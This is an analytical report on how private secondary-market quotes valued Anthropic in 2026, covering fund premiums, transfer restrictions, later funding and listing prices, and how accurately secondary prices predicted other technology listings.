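A fund's share price implies a price for Anthropic, which depends on how buyers value the fund's other holdings. VCX closed at $262 on 26 March, compared with estimated net assets of $18.97 a share, according to Bloomberg's *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report* (2026). Anthropic made up 21% of those assets, so each fund share contained $3.98 of Anthropic and $14.99 of everything else. If buyers valued everything else at $14.99, they were paying $247 for the Anthropic portion, or 62 times its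 stated value. If they were paying the same premium on every holding, they were paying 13.8 times Anthropic's stated value.

The table applies both calculations to three VCX prices, assuming the fund valued Anthropic at the Series G's $380 billion. The peak comes from Morningstar's *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*, which uses slightly lower net assets of $18.26 a share. The last row uses a 585% premium, probably from April, that InvestorPlace's *The VCX Frenzy Is a Warning for AI IPO Investors* mentions.

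| VCX price | Multiple of net assets | Implied valuation, same premium on every holding | Implied valuation, whole premium on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of $575, 25 March | 31.5 | $12 trillion | $56 trillion |
| $262, 26 March | 13.8 | $5.2 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 585% premium | 6.9 | $2.6 trillion | $11 trillion |

The $380 billion assumption is roughly right. Fundrise reported that the fund's net assets per share rose 13.4% in January and 18.4% over the first quarter, which leaves about 4% for February and March. Anthropic made up 21% of the fund, so raising its valuation from $380 billion to Morningstar's $557 billion would alone have added almost 10%. Unless other holdings lost value, the fund was still valuing Anthropic well below its secondary price. If the starting value was higher than $380 billion, the implied valuations would be even larger.

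VCX's share price in March implied that Anthropic was worth $5 trillion, but the fund's premium mostly reflected a rush for its own shares, not a belief in that valuation. VCX is a closed-end fund, so investors cannot redeem their shares for part of its assets, and its price can stay far from the value of those assets. Financial Samurai's *VCX vs DXYZ*, whose author owns shares in the fund, says VCX traded below $30 in August.

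Destiny Tech100, another listed fund, had a much smaller premium, but it is also weak evidence of Anthropic's value. InvestorPlace puts the fund's price at 33% above net assets, which would imply $505 billion for Anthropic if the premium applied equally to every holding. But the fund's largest investment was SpaceX, and the net asset figure dated from the end of 2025. Destiny Tech100 (2026) reported that it had since added to its exposure to Anthropic. CEF Connect puts the fund's total annual costs at 4.53%. InvestorPlace also describes a fund with a large stake in OpenAI that traded at a discount of 25% to 30%.

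### Anthropic's notice and the replies

On 12 May, Anthropic updated a notice on its support site to name eight firms that it said were not authorized to buy or sell its shares: Forge Global, Hiive, Sydecar, Open Door Partners, Lionheart Ventures, UpMarket, Unicorns Exchange and Pachamama.

In its notice, Anthropic (2026) states that its bylaws restrict transfers of preferred and common stock. Any sale of its stock, or of "any interest" in it, is void without board approval, and the company will not recognize the buyer as a stockholder. SPVs may not acquire the stock. Anthropic also warns that forward contracts and tokens sold to the public may be worthless, and tells readers to assume that any offer of even indirect access is invalid.

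Anthropic first published the notice on 11 February, two months before the April quotes. Bloomberg describes the earlier version as a warning about fake share certificates, so it may not have spelled out the ban on SPVs. The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally* says that Anthropic's shareholder agreements had long contained the restrictions, and that eager buyers had overlooked them.

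OnlyCFO gives several reasons why companies impose such rules. US law requires a company with too many shareholders to file public reports even if its shares are not listed. Open trading at high prices can also raise the exercise price of new employees' options, which makes the options less valuable.

Forge and Hiive both replied that they handled only approved transfers. Forge also added a warning to its Anthropic page about unapproved sales, according to Quartz (2026). Hiive's chief executive, Sim Desai, complained that Anthropic had not contacted the firm before naming it and had damaged its reputation.

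Two other firms gave buyers less reassurance. Sydecar, which administers SPVs, said it required each deal's organizers to confirm that they had reviewed the transfer rules and obtained the necessary consents. Unicorns Exchange described itself as a matchmaker and said the parties it introduced were responsible for checking their own deals. It stopped offering Anthropic shares after the notice. The remaining four firms did not respond to Bloomberg.

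Later in May, Anthropic removed Forge, Hiive, Sydecar and Lionheart from the list. The removals are consistent with what Forge and Hiive had said about approvals, but do not validate any particular sale. The current notice says that removing a firm does not mean Anthropic approves any related investment vehicle.

The replies from Forge and Hiive also cover only completed transfers, so Anthropic may never have approved some of the orders behind their April prices.

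### Could Anthropic refuse to recognize an older sale?

Anthropic calls unapproved transfers void, which is stricter than calling them voidable. OnlyCFO explains that a voidable contract stands until one side cancels it, whereas a void one never had legal force. If a transfer is void, the seller remains the shareholder on Anthropic's books, and the buyer can at most make a claim against the seller.

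Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Axios reports that under Delaware law, a restriction imposed after someone has acquired shares needs that holder's approval. Suppose an investor bought shares in 2022 and the company restricted transfers in 2024. If she never accepted the restriction, she could argue that she was still free to sell, and her buyer would have a better claim to recognition than someone who bought from a holder who had accepted it.

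The rule probably matters most for Anthropic's earliest investors. Axios reports that start-ups normally restrict transfers of common stock, while restrictions on preferred stock vary and become much more common once a company is worth over $10 billion. Forge Global lists Anthropic's valuation as $18.4 billion in March 2024. If Anthropic followed the usual pattern, preferred shares sold before then are the most likely to have been issued without a restriction. But investors often sign revised agreements at each new round, and those signatures could count as acceptance of later restrictions. The notice does not give the date Anthropic adopted its restrictions, and the company declined to tell Axios whether it approves transfers.

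### What happened to the disputed holdings?

It is largely unclear what had happened to the disputed holdings by the time Anthropic listed on 19 November. By 11 August, Anthropic (2026) named only Unicorns Exchange, and it still did in October. The October version also dropped the May version's suggestion that firms selling to the public were probably engaged in fraud, but it still called unapproved transfers void.

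Axios had predicted in May that Anthropic would do little to enforce its warning, because fighting over small holdings could delay the listing. OnlyCFO also expected most disputes to end privately, with sellers paying their buyers once they had cash from the listing. Such settlements would leave little public record.

Anthropic became stricter about new shareholders. Clara Vydyanath of Underline Capital told Garfinkle in September that the company had "really tightened its process". She said fund managers who already owned shares were selling them in blocks of $20 million to $100 million. Informal offers also continued. *Anthropic Pre-IPO Shares Offer?* (Stone, 2026) found that SPV stakes and tokens were still circulating at the end of October. In November, one seller was offering more than $1 billion of existing shares through an SPV, according to Lasmarias.

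The listing did not immediately test all of these claims. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders still had billions of shares they could not yet sell. A holder who had promised such shares to an SPV or a forward buyer could not sell them to raise the cash, so some failures may come to light only later.

### What was an April quote a price of?

An April quote was a price for Anthropic stock only if a buyer could have paid that amount and received shares that Anthropic recognized. The reports of 23 April do not say whether the bids and asks were for direct transfers or for units in SPVs.

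Fees alone could make a large difference. If an SPV seller quoted a $1 trillion valuation that included the 7% fees from the example, the underlying shares were valued at only $935 billion. If the quote excluded the fees, the buyer was paying a price equivalent to a $1.07 trillion valuation.

The risk of losing the investment has the opposite effect. A buyer who thought Anthropic was worth $1 trillion, but saw a 10% chance that her units would be worthless, should have offered no more than $900 billion before fees. Two people with the same opinion of the company could therefore have quoted $900 billion and $1.07 trillion, a spread of 19%. The asks reported on 23 April were 20% apart. Some of that gap may have reflected fees and legal risk rather than different views of what Anthropic was worth.

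Not every buyer will have made that deduction. The PreStocks token fell sharply after a notice that had no news about Anthropic's business, which suggests that many of its buyers had not accounted for the legal risk. If SPV buyers made the same mistake, they bid too much for what they were getting. The notice may even have raised the price of shares with approval, by giving buyers a reason to pay extra for them.

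The purchases that Anthropic clearly approved, in the staff tender and by Amazon and Google, were all at a $350 billion valuation, but Anthropic had chosen those buyers. It is not known what an outside investor would have paid for approved shares on the open market in April.

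## How did the April prices compare with what investors paid later?

In late May 2026, investors in Anthropic's Series H paid $589 for new shares. When Anthropic listed in November, it sold its shares at $83, equivalent to $830 for a share bought in April. That was 77% above Caplight's mid-April estimate and 22% above the $1 trillion quote from Forge's chief executive, but 8% below Hiive's price.

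The $83 and $830 prices differ because of a share split. Anthropic replaced each old share with ten new ones on 17 September, according to a notice on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (*Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分*, 2026). The split covered Class A shares, which carry votes, and Class N shares, which generally don't. Prices below are per old share unless stated otherwise.

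### Series H, five weeks after the trillion-dollar quotes

Anthropic closed the Series H on 28 May at $589.01 a share and a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Forge Global lists two blocks at that price, totaling 101 million shares and $59.5 billion. The other $5.5 billion of the round paid for the much cheaper shares that probably came from old convertible notes.

The $965 billion Series H valuation was 3.5% below the $1 trillion that Forge's chief executive quoted on 23 April. Anthropic had more shares by late May, so the Series H share price was 14% below the $682 that $1 trillion implies on the February share count. If the chief executive was already using a share count as large as the one in May, the difference in share price was also 3.5%. The Series H price was 35% below Hiive's $900 and 26% above Caplight's $469.

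The Series H round is a better check on the April quotes than the listing is, partly because investors may have settled its price in April. The offers Anthropic was considering on 29 April were close to the round's final terms, so large investors were discussing roughly the Series H price within a week of brokers quoting $655 to $784 a share. These investors were also better informed than most secondary buyers and were committing far more money.

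Still, the shares might have sold for more than $589. Anthropic chose who could invest, and a company may accept a lower price to get investors it wants or to finish a round quickly. The listing price, less than six months later, was also 41% higher than what the Series H investors had paid. They may have got a bargain, or Anthropic's prospects may have improved after May.

### The secondary price in July

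By July, secondary prices were again above the Series H price. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, reported an implied valuation of $1.2 trillion and almost no sellers. Based on the Series H share count, that valuation works out to $733 a share, 24% more than investors had paid for new shares six weeks earlier.

Dina adds that the same market had valued Anthropic at $1 trillion barely three months earlier, which would make the increase 20%. This probably compares figures from two sources, because the $1.2 trillion was Caplight's figure, while the best-known $1 trillion quote in April came from Forge. Caplight's April estimate was $688 billion, so by its figures Anthropic's valuation had risen by 74% and the implied share price by about 56%.

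A buyer who paid $733 in July was 13% ahead at the listing price.

### The listing and the first two weeks of trading

On 18 November, Anthropic set the final price of its new shares at $5 above the top of its proposed range. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports strong demand and puts the fully diluted valuation at about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic (2026) reported that it sold 1.127 billion new shares in the offering for $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares privately at the same price. Investors therefore completed $119.5 billion of purchases at the listing price, more than ten times the combined value of the trades that all the main private platforms reported for all companies over a year.

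Trading began on 19 November at $111.50 per new share, 34% above the listing price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price fell to nearly $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main US indexes reached seven-month lows on worries about AI.

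The shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November and touched $73.85 the following week, 11% below the listing price. They then recovered quickly, closing at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports a close of $119.68 on 3 December after a high of $123.18. But the article was published about three hours before trading ended that day, so the $119.68 was probably a price from during the session or the previous day's close. The 30 November close is safer to use, although the shares were clearly higher a few days later.

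### What April buyers gained or lost

The table shows the gain or loss, before fees, for four buyers at each later price. The first bought new shares in the Series G in February. The other three are assumed to have paid the April prices from Caplight, Forge's chief executive and Hiive.

| Later price | Per old share | Series G, paid $259 | Caplight, paid $469 | Forge, paid $682 | Hiive, paid $900 |
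|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series H, 28 May | $589 | +127% | +26% | −14% | −35% |
| Caplight, July | $733 | +183% | +56% | +7% | −19% |
| Listing price, 18 November | $830 | +220% | +77% | +22% | −8% |
| Close, 19 November | $972 | +275% | +107% | +42% | +8% |
| Close, 20 November | $883 | +241% | +88% | +29% | −2% |
| Low, 23–27 November | $739 | +185% | +57% | +8% | −18% |
| Close, 30 November | $1,065 | +311% | +127% | +56% | +18% |

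A buyer at $682 had a gain at every price in the table from July onward. Even a buyer at $784, the highest ask reported on 23 April, had a 6% gain at the listing price. A buyer at $900, Hiive's April price, moved between loss and gain three times in under two weeks, so whether that price looks too high depends on the day chosen for the comparison.

Probably no one could have earned the 77% in the Caplight column, because Caplight's figure was an estimate and brokers said at the time that hardly anyone was selling. A buyer at the 30 April Forge Price of $264.57 would have been 214% ahead at the listing price, but Forge warned that people might not be able to trade at the Forge Price, and other buyers were offering more than twice as much.

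For the same reason, these returns cannot show which platform was most accurate. The lowest April figure always produces the highest return, even if no seller would have accepted that price.

Comparing company valuations instead of share prices would also give the wrong return. An April buyer at a $1 trillion valuation who read that Anthropic had listed at $1.5 trillion might think she had made 50%. Her shares had gained 22%, and most of the difference comes from growth in the share count. A valuation based on outstanding shares would instead understate her gain. MarketWatch gives about 13.4 billion outstanding shares after the listing, worth $1.11 trillion at $83 each, so she would seem to have made only 11%.

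### Fees and lock-ups

Anyone who had bought through an SPV lost a large part of the gain to fees. The next table values the shares at the listing price and applies the fees assumed earlier: 3% for a direct purchase and, for each SPV, 5% on entry, 2% for one year and 20% of any profit.

| Price paid in April | No fees | Direct purchase | One SPV | SPV inside an SPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $469 | +77% | +72% | +52% | +34% |
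| $682 | +22% | +18% | +11% | +3% |
| $900 | −8% | −10% | −14% | −19% |

A buyer who invested at the $1 trillion valuation through two layers of SPVs made almost no profit in seven months, although the share price rose by more than a fifth. If an SPV had no valid claim on any shares, she would have lost her entire investment regardless of the share price.

Most of these gains were also still unrealized in early December. Existing holders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing in which they may not sell. According to MarketWatch, Anthropic's lock-ups and similar agreements covered about 15.5 billion new shares, including shares that options, stock units and convertible notes could create. Staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading, but outside investors could not use that exception.

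The next 303 million shares can be sold from 15 December, and another 303 million from 5 January. A further 353 million follow on 19 January, and the same number on 2 February. By then, about 1.6 billion shares will have become available, not counting those sold in the listing. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, and the rest in stages over the following year.

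An investor who bought from an employee in April therefore generally could not have sold at the prices in the first table. A few existing holders sold in the listing, but they supplied only 23.6 million new shares, about 2% of the offering. Everyone else's return depends on the price when their shares are released. Investors in an SPV may have to wait longer, because its manager has to sell the shares or hand them over to the investors.

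### The staff tender and Anthropic's accounts

The staff tender that closed around the start of April is the best record of what buyers paid in Anthropic-approved purchases from employees. If the price was about $259, as the terms suggest, employees who sold received less than a third of the listing price. The $5.5 billion of stock that Zheng and Wilkins say changed hands would have been worth about $17.6 billion at $830 a share. Judging by prices since then, employees who refused to sell at a $350 billion valuation were right to expect more.

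The $72 billion charge on Anthropic's convertible notes for the first half of 2026 gives a rougher indication of how the company valued its shares, since Mowshowitz attributes the charge to the rising stock. If the charge relates mainly to the 163 million cheap shares in the Series H, it comes to about $441 a share. Subtracting that from the Series H price gives a share value of about $148 at the start of the year, close to the $140.97 that investors had paid in the Series F.

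On this reading, the accounts used prices from funding rounds instead of secondary quotes. If they had used a figure like Caplight's $733 for the end of June, the starting value would have been about $292, which is hard to believe because new investors paid only $259 in February. The estimate depends on how many shares the notes covered, and the value in April can't be worked out from a charge for the whole half-year.

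### Why a higher price later does not prove the April prices right

A share price in April should have reflected every possible outcome for Anthropic, weighted by its likelihood, but only one of those outcomes had happened by November.

In its analysis of the Series H, the research firm PitchBook (2026) found that a $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, which for Anthropic are largely computing costs. PitchBook estimated that the margin was about 44% in the second quarter. If the margin fell below 35%, fair value would be 70% to 81% lower.

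Suppose a share bought in April would be worth either $830 in November if things went well, or $147, a quarter of the Series H price, if margins disappointed. If we ignore fees and any reward for taking risk, each April price would have been fair only at a particular chance of success.

| Price | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| Caplight's estimate, $469 | 47% |
| Series H, $589 | 65% |
| Forge's chief executive, $682 | 78% |
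| Hiive, $900 | Not possible, since the price is above both outcomes |

If the real chance was 60%, a fair price was $557, and the buyer at $682 overpaid by 22%. She would still have made money in November, because the more likely outcome happened. If the chance was 90%, she got a bargain. The listing price is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether she overpaid, and a fall to $147 could not have shown it either.

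The example makes Hiive's prices look worse than they should because its best outcome is $830. Investors could hope for more, and the shares traded above $900 per old share on several days. Paying that price made sense only if there was some chance of a much better outcome.

Anthropic's later results were also unknown in April. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. This is $68 billion at a yearly rate, more than twice the $30 billion run rate that Anthropic had announced in April. However, the second quarter's $974 million operating profit turned into a loss in the third. Revenue growth also slowed to about 50% from the second quarter to the third, after revenue had more than doubled the quarter before.

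The buyers at $1 trillion seem to have already paid for much of the revenue growth that followed. They paid about 33 times run-rate revenue, while the fully diluted valuation at the listing was about 22 times revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue more than doubled, but the share price rose only 22%, because investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue and there were more shares. If revenue had grown more slowly, these buyers could easily have lost money.

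Prices since the listing are also an imperfect standard. The highest price reported by 3 December was 67% above the low of the previous week, and Anthropic's long-term prospects probably did not change that much in a few days. The listing put only about 8% of the outstanding shares on the market, so scarcity may have supported the price in November as it did in April. Releases from lock-up will reduce that effect.

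Index funds may also add to demand. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) reports that Nasdaq changed its rules in May so that some very large new companies can join its Nasdaq-100 index quickly. Funds that track the index have to buy a company's shares when it joins, whatever the price. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report from 4 December, says that Anthropic's coming admission to the index could push the shares up further.

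## How well have secondary prices predicted listing prices at other companies?

At eight technology companies that listed in 2025 and 2026, the last prices on Forge and Hiive differed from the listing price by a median of 16%, with errors ranging from 3% to 86%. Most of these prices date from the final weeks before the listing, when buyers could already read the company's prospectus. Anthropic's April quotes came almost seven months before its listing, and the limited evidence on prices from that far ahead suggests larger errors.

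Unless stated otherwise, errors below are percentages of the listing price, so +10% means that the secondary price was 10% too high.

### SpaceX

SpaceX is the closest comparison. It was one of the most traded private companies, and it listed five months before Anthropic at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Hiive's *SpaceX stock*. SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each, and the stock closed at $160.95 on 12 June, its first day of trading (Michigan Public, 2026).

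The last secondary prices were close to $135. Forge Global's *SpaceX bolsters IPO momentum as new company pipeline fills up* (2026) gives a final Forge Price of $128.84, 5% below that figure. Smalera (2026) gives Hiive's price on 9 June as $144.92, 7% above it.

SpaceX had fixed the $135 price before it began presenting the offering to investors on 4 June, so anyone trading on 8 or 9 June already knew it. This was therefore hardly a test of a private price, although Smalera called it the "cleanest test yet". Even with the offering price known, Hiive's price was 12% above Forge's.

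Earlier prices are more informative. SpaceX split its shares before listing. The split was apparently five for one, because the Forge Price was $632.98 in May, according to Forge Global's *SpaceX*, and about a fifth of that in June. The table adjusts older prices for the split. The December and early February prices come from Forge Global, and the 23 February price comes from Forge Global's *SpaceX stock*. The May prices, including one from the data firm Notice.co, come from Space Odyssey Hub, a small website.

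| Date | Source of price | Price per new share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Forge | $84 | −38% |
| Early February 2026 | Forge | $110 | −19% |
| 23 February | Forge | $120 | −11% |
| 12–13 May | Notice.co | $109 | −19% |
| 12–13 May | Forge | $127 | −6% |
| 12–13 May | Hiive | $150 | +11% |
| 8 June | Forge | $129 | −5% |
| 9 June | Hiive | $145 | +7% |

Part of the December error reflects SpaceX's takeover of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February. But the price was also low compared with press reports at the time. Fortune (2025) wrote in December that SpaceX was aiming to list at about $1.5 trillion, while insiders were selling shares at a valuation of $800 billion. Buyers had good reason to discount a target, but the Forge Price had just jumped to $421 per old share with the insider sale, so it seems to have followed the latest price the company had approved, as it did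 with Anthropic in April.

In mid-May, Hiive's price was 38% above Notice.co's, and the listing price was between the two. The average of the three platforms' prices was $129, 5% below the listing price. Averaging helps when some platforms' prices are too high and others are too low, which isn't always the case.

### Seven other listings

The table gives the last available price from each platform, with its error in brackets.

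| Company | Listed | Forge Price | Hiive price | Listing price | First close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (AI data centers) | March 2025 | – | $74.24 (+86%) | $40 | $40 |
| Chime (online banking) | June 2025 | $31.50 (+17%) | $31.75 (+18%) | $27 | $37.11 |
| Figma (design software) | July 2025 | $38.00 (+15%) | $35.82 (+9%) | $33 | $115.50 |
| Klarna (payments) | September 2025 | $37.31 (−7%) | – | $40 | $45.82 |
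| Netskope (network security) | September 2025 | $14.22 (−25%) | – | $19 | – |
| HawkEye 360 (satellite data) | May 2026 | – | $15.00 (−42%) | $26 | $34 |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | May 2026 | $113.50 (−39%) | $179.89 (−3%) | $185 | $311.07 |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $128.84 (−5%) | $144.92 (+7%) | $135 | $160.95 |

Six of the twelve secondary prices were too high and six too low. The largest error was at CoreWeave, where Hiive's *CoreWeave Stock* gives a final price of $74.24. Access IPOs, a site that covers new listings, reports that several sales closed on Hiive at similar prices in late February 2025, at $1,400 to $1,450 a share, or $70 to $72.50 after what appears to have been a 20-for-one split. CoreWeave then proposed a range of $47 to $55 for its offering and had to settle for $40. According to ION Analytics, the offering had to be restructured and needed support from Nvidia. Like Anthropic,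 CoreWeave was a sought-after AI company, yet private buyers had paid far more for its shares than public investors would a month later.

Hiive's final price for HawkEye 360 was instead too low, at $15 compared with a listing price of $26. Forge Global's *Startup News* dates the Klarna and Netskope prices to 26 August 2025, about two weeks before Klarna listed and three weeks before Netskope did. Klarna's price was already in line with press reports of the valuation the company was seeking, so the news may explain the small error better than private buyers' judgment does.

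Forge's and Hiive's prices for Cerebras shares differed by more than a third. The last Forge Price was close to the company's first proposed range of $115 to $125. Cerebras raised the range as demand grew and finally sold shares at $185, well above the Forge Price but close to Hiive's.

Hiive's accuracy is harder to judge because its "final" prices can change after a company has listed, and a forecast should not change once the result is known. On 29 May 2026, Hiive replaced the method it had used in April with a model that combines agreed transactions with the midpoint between bids and asks. Its *Cerebras Systems stock* shows two final prices, $179.89 and $191.33. Its *Chime Stock* gave a final price of $32.29 in an earlier version and now gives $31.75. Its *Figma Stock* gave $36.57 in an older version and $35.82 in a newer one. The changes are small, but in all three cases the figure that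 appears to come from the new method is closer to the listing price.

### Which later price is the right standard?

When secondary prices are compared with the first day's close, the median error rises to 42% of the closing price, and every secondary price except CoreWeave's was too low. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Klarna rises 14.6% in NYSE debut* (2025) reports that Klarna closed at $45.82, which makes its Forge Price 19% too low instead of 7%.

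First-day prices can be very unstable, though. Figma closed its first day at $115.50, three and a half times its listing price, with only 8.71% of its shares available to trade. Eleven months later, the shares were at $18.09. Forge Global's *As pipeline fills, IPO performance remains uneven* (2026) tracks 20 listings since the start of 2025 and finds that only seven were above their listing price on 30 June 2026. The median share in its table had lost 24%. SpaceX was at $170.86 that day and at $136.08 two weeks later.

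Whether a secondary price looks too high depends on the date used for comparison, as with Hiive's price for Anthropic. Someone who paid Hiive's $74.24 for CoreWeave, the most overpriced share in the table relative to its listing price, had gained 34% by 30 June 2026. A buyer at Figma's Forge Price, which was only 15% above the listing price, had lost 52% by then.

### Were secondary prices better than the last funding round?

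Secondary prices came closer to the listing price than the last funding round did at both Chime and Figma. Forge Global's *Chime Upcoming IPO* valued Chime at $11.37 billion ten days before it listed, compared with $25 billion in its 2021 round. Chime's listing valuation was 62% below the 2021 figure, according to the legal blog freewritings.law (2025), or about $9.5 billion, so the 2021 valuation was 163% too high. Forge Global's *Figma Upcoming IPO* gives a share price of $21.30 in Figma's 2021 round, 35% below the listing price.

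These rounds were about four years old, so secondary prices reflected a lot of newer information. Their advantage would probably be smaller for a company that had just raised money. Gornall and Strebulaev found that a round can also overstate a company's value because the newest shares carry special rights.

### LinkedIn in 2011

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, sold its shares at $45 when it listed in May 2011. Primack (2011), in *What LinkedIn IPO means for private markets?*, reports that they had traded at $35 in February and March on SecondMarket, an early marketplace for private shares. This was 22% below the listing price.

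Primack considered this a success for the private market. Secondary buyers have to wait for a listing and see less financial information, so they should pay somewhat less than the public does later. Half of the twelve prices from 2025 and 2026 fail that standard, because they were higher than the price at which the company sold shares to the public.

### What the studies measure

PitchBook's quarterly review by Zheng and Wilkins is the broadest source on the American market, but it measures the market's size and does not compare secondary prices with later listings. It estimates that investors directly traded $107.1 billion of private shares in the year to June 2026 (range $90.3 billion to $123.9 billion). Sales of stakes arranged by fund managers bring the total to $121.7 billion.

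Recorded deals account for only $29.7 billion of this, or 28% of the direct trades. Tender offers made up $19.1 billion of that, and trades through platforms and brokers made up about $10.6 billion. Zheng and Wilkins estimated the rest from the ownership of 65 heavily traded companies. They assumed a 30% chance that holders would sell stakes from funding rounds more than ten years old, 15% for those from five to ten years ago and 1% for more recent ones. Including OpenAI and Anthropic raises the estimate of unrecorded sales from $60.6 billion to $94.2 billion. Published prices are therefore based on a small, recorded part of a market whose total size is uncertain.

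Academic work also gives little direct help. *Secondary Markets for Private Company Shares* (Livne, 2012), a New York University paper written shortly before Facebook's listing, examined whether secondary data could predict how a share would move after listing, not whether they could predict the listing price.

MSCI's *Uncovering Value in Venture-Capital Growth Markets* compared secondary prices with the values that investment funds report for their private holdings. It found that the funds' valuations were smoother and slower to adjust, while secondary prices started close to the price in the last funding round and moved away from it as news arrived. Fundrise's fund fits this pattern, since in March it still valued Anthropic well below the secondary price. But MSCI, which sells investment data, treats a secondary trade as evidence of what a company is worth, so its comparison can show that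 funds react late but not that secondary prices were right.

### The companies that never listed

All these comparisons cover only companies that listed. Suppose 100 private companies each have a secondary price of $100. Half do well and list at $130, while the other half do badly, stay private and are worth $70. The average value is $100, so the secondary price was right on average. A study of the listings alone would find that it was 23% too low.

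The trading platform EquityZen measured returns on companies that listed in 2025, including CoreWeave, Circle and Figma, from their Series E rounds to September 2025. It concluded that most of the gains came before the listing. The results exclude investors in companies that never listed, and EquityZen earns money when people buy private shares.

Forge data in the PitchBook review give an idea of what such studies leave out. Among companies that last raised money in 2021, the median trade was 59% below the price of that round. The discount was 54% for companies whose last round was in 2022, 20% for 2024 and zero for 2026. Many of the companies that haven't raised money since 2021 or 2022 probably couldn't do so, or list, at a price their investors would accept.

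Trading is also concentrated in a few companies. On Hiive, the top five accounted for 50.3% of trading value in the second quarter of 2026, and the top 20 for 86%. The small errors at SpaceX are therefore weak evidence of how accurate prices are for companies whose shares rarely trade. It is hard to tell which group Anthropic resembles more, because it had as much attention as SpaceX but very few shares for sale.

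Anthropic's premium over its last round was also unusual. In April 2026, the median trade on Forge was 19% below the company's last round, and only one in ten was 92% or more above it. Caplight's estimate for Anthropic, 81% above the Series G valuation, was high but below the top tenth, while the $1 trillion quote was well within it. In the second quarter, 62% of the AI trades on EquityZen were above the last round. By June, the median trade on Forge had reached the level of the last round for the first time since February 2022.

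### How large an error to expect

In the last few weeks before a listing, secondary prices are commonly off by 10% to 20%. Much larger errors are not rare, and three of the twelve prices in the table were off by more than 35%.

A secondary price several months before a listing can be expected to miss the listing price by about a third in either direction. SpaceX's Forge Price was 11% to 38% below its listing price from December to February, and LinkedIn's secondary price was 22% below two to three months before its listing. Figma's Forge Price was about 44% below the listing price a year before the company listed, and it doubled over that year.

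A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose a secondary price is exactly right, and the share then fluctuates like a volatile technology stock, with a standard deviation of 60% a year. There is an even chance that its value moves by more than about 30% over seven months. Combining this with the 16% median error seen just before listings gives a typical error of about 35%. By this standard, Caplight's April estimate for Anthropic, 43% below the listing price, was somewhat less accurate than usual, and Hiive's price, 8% above it, was unusually close.

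The evidence for this range is weak because the longer-range prices come from three companies, all of which listed successfully, and the calculation depends on an assumed volatility. Overestimates are probably more common than in these cases, because a company whose value falls well below its secondary price is less likely to list.
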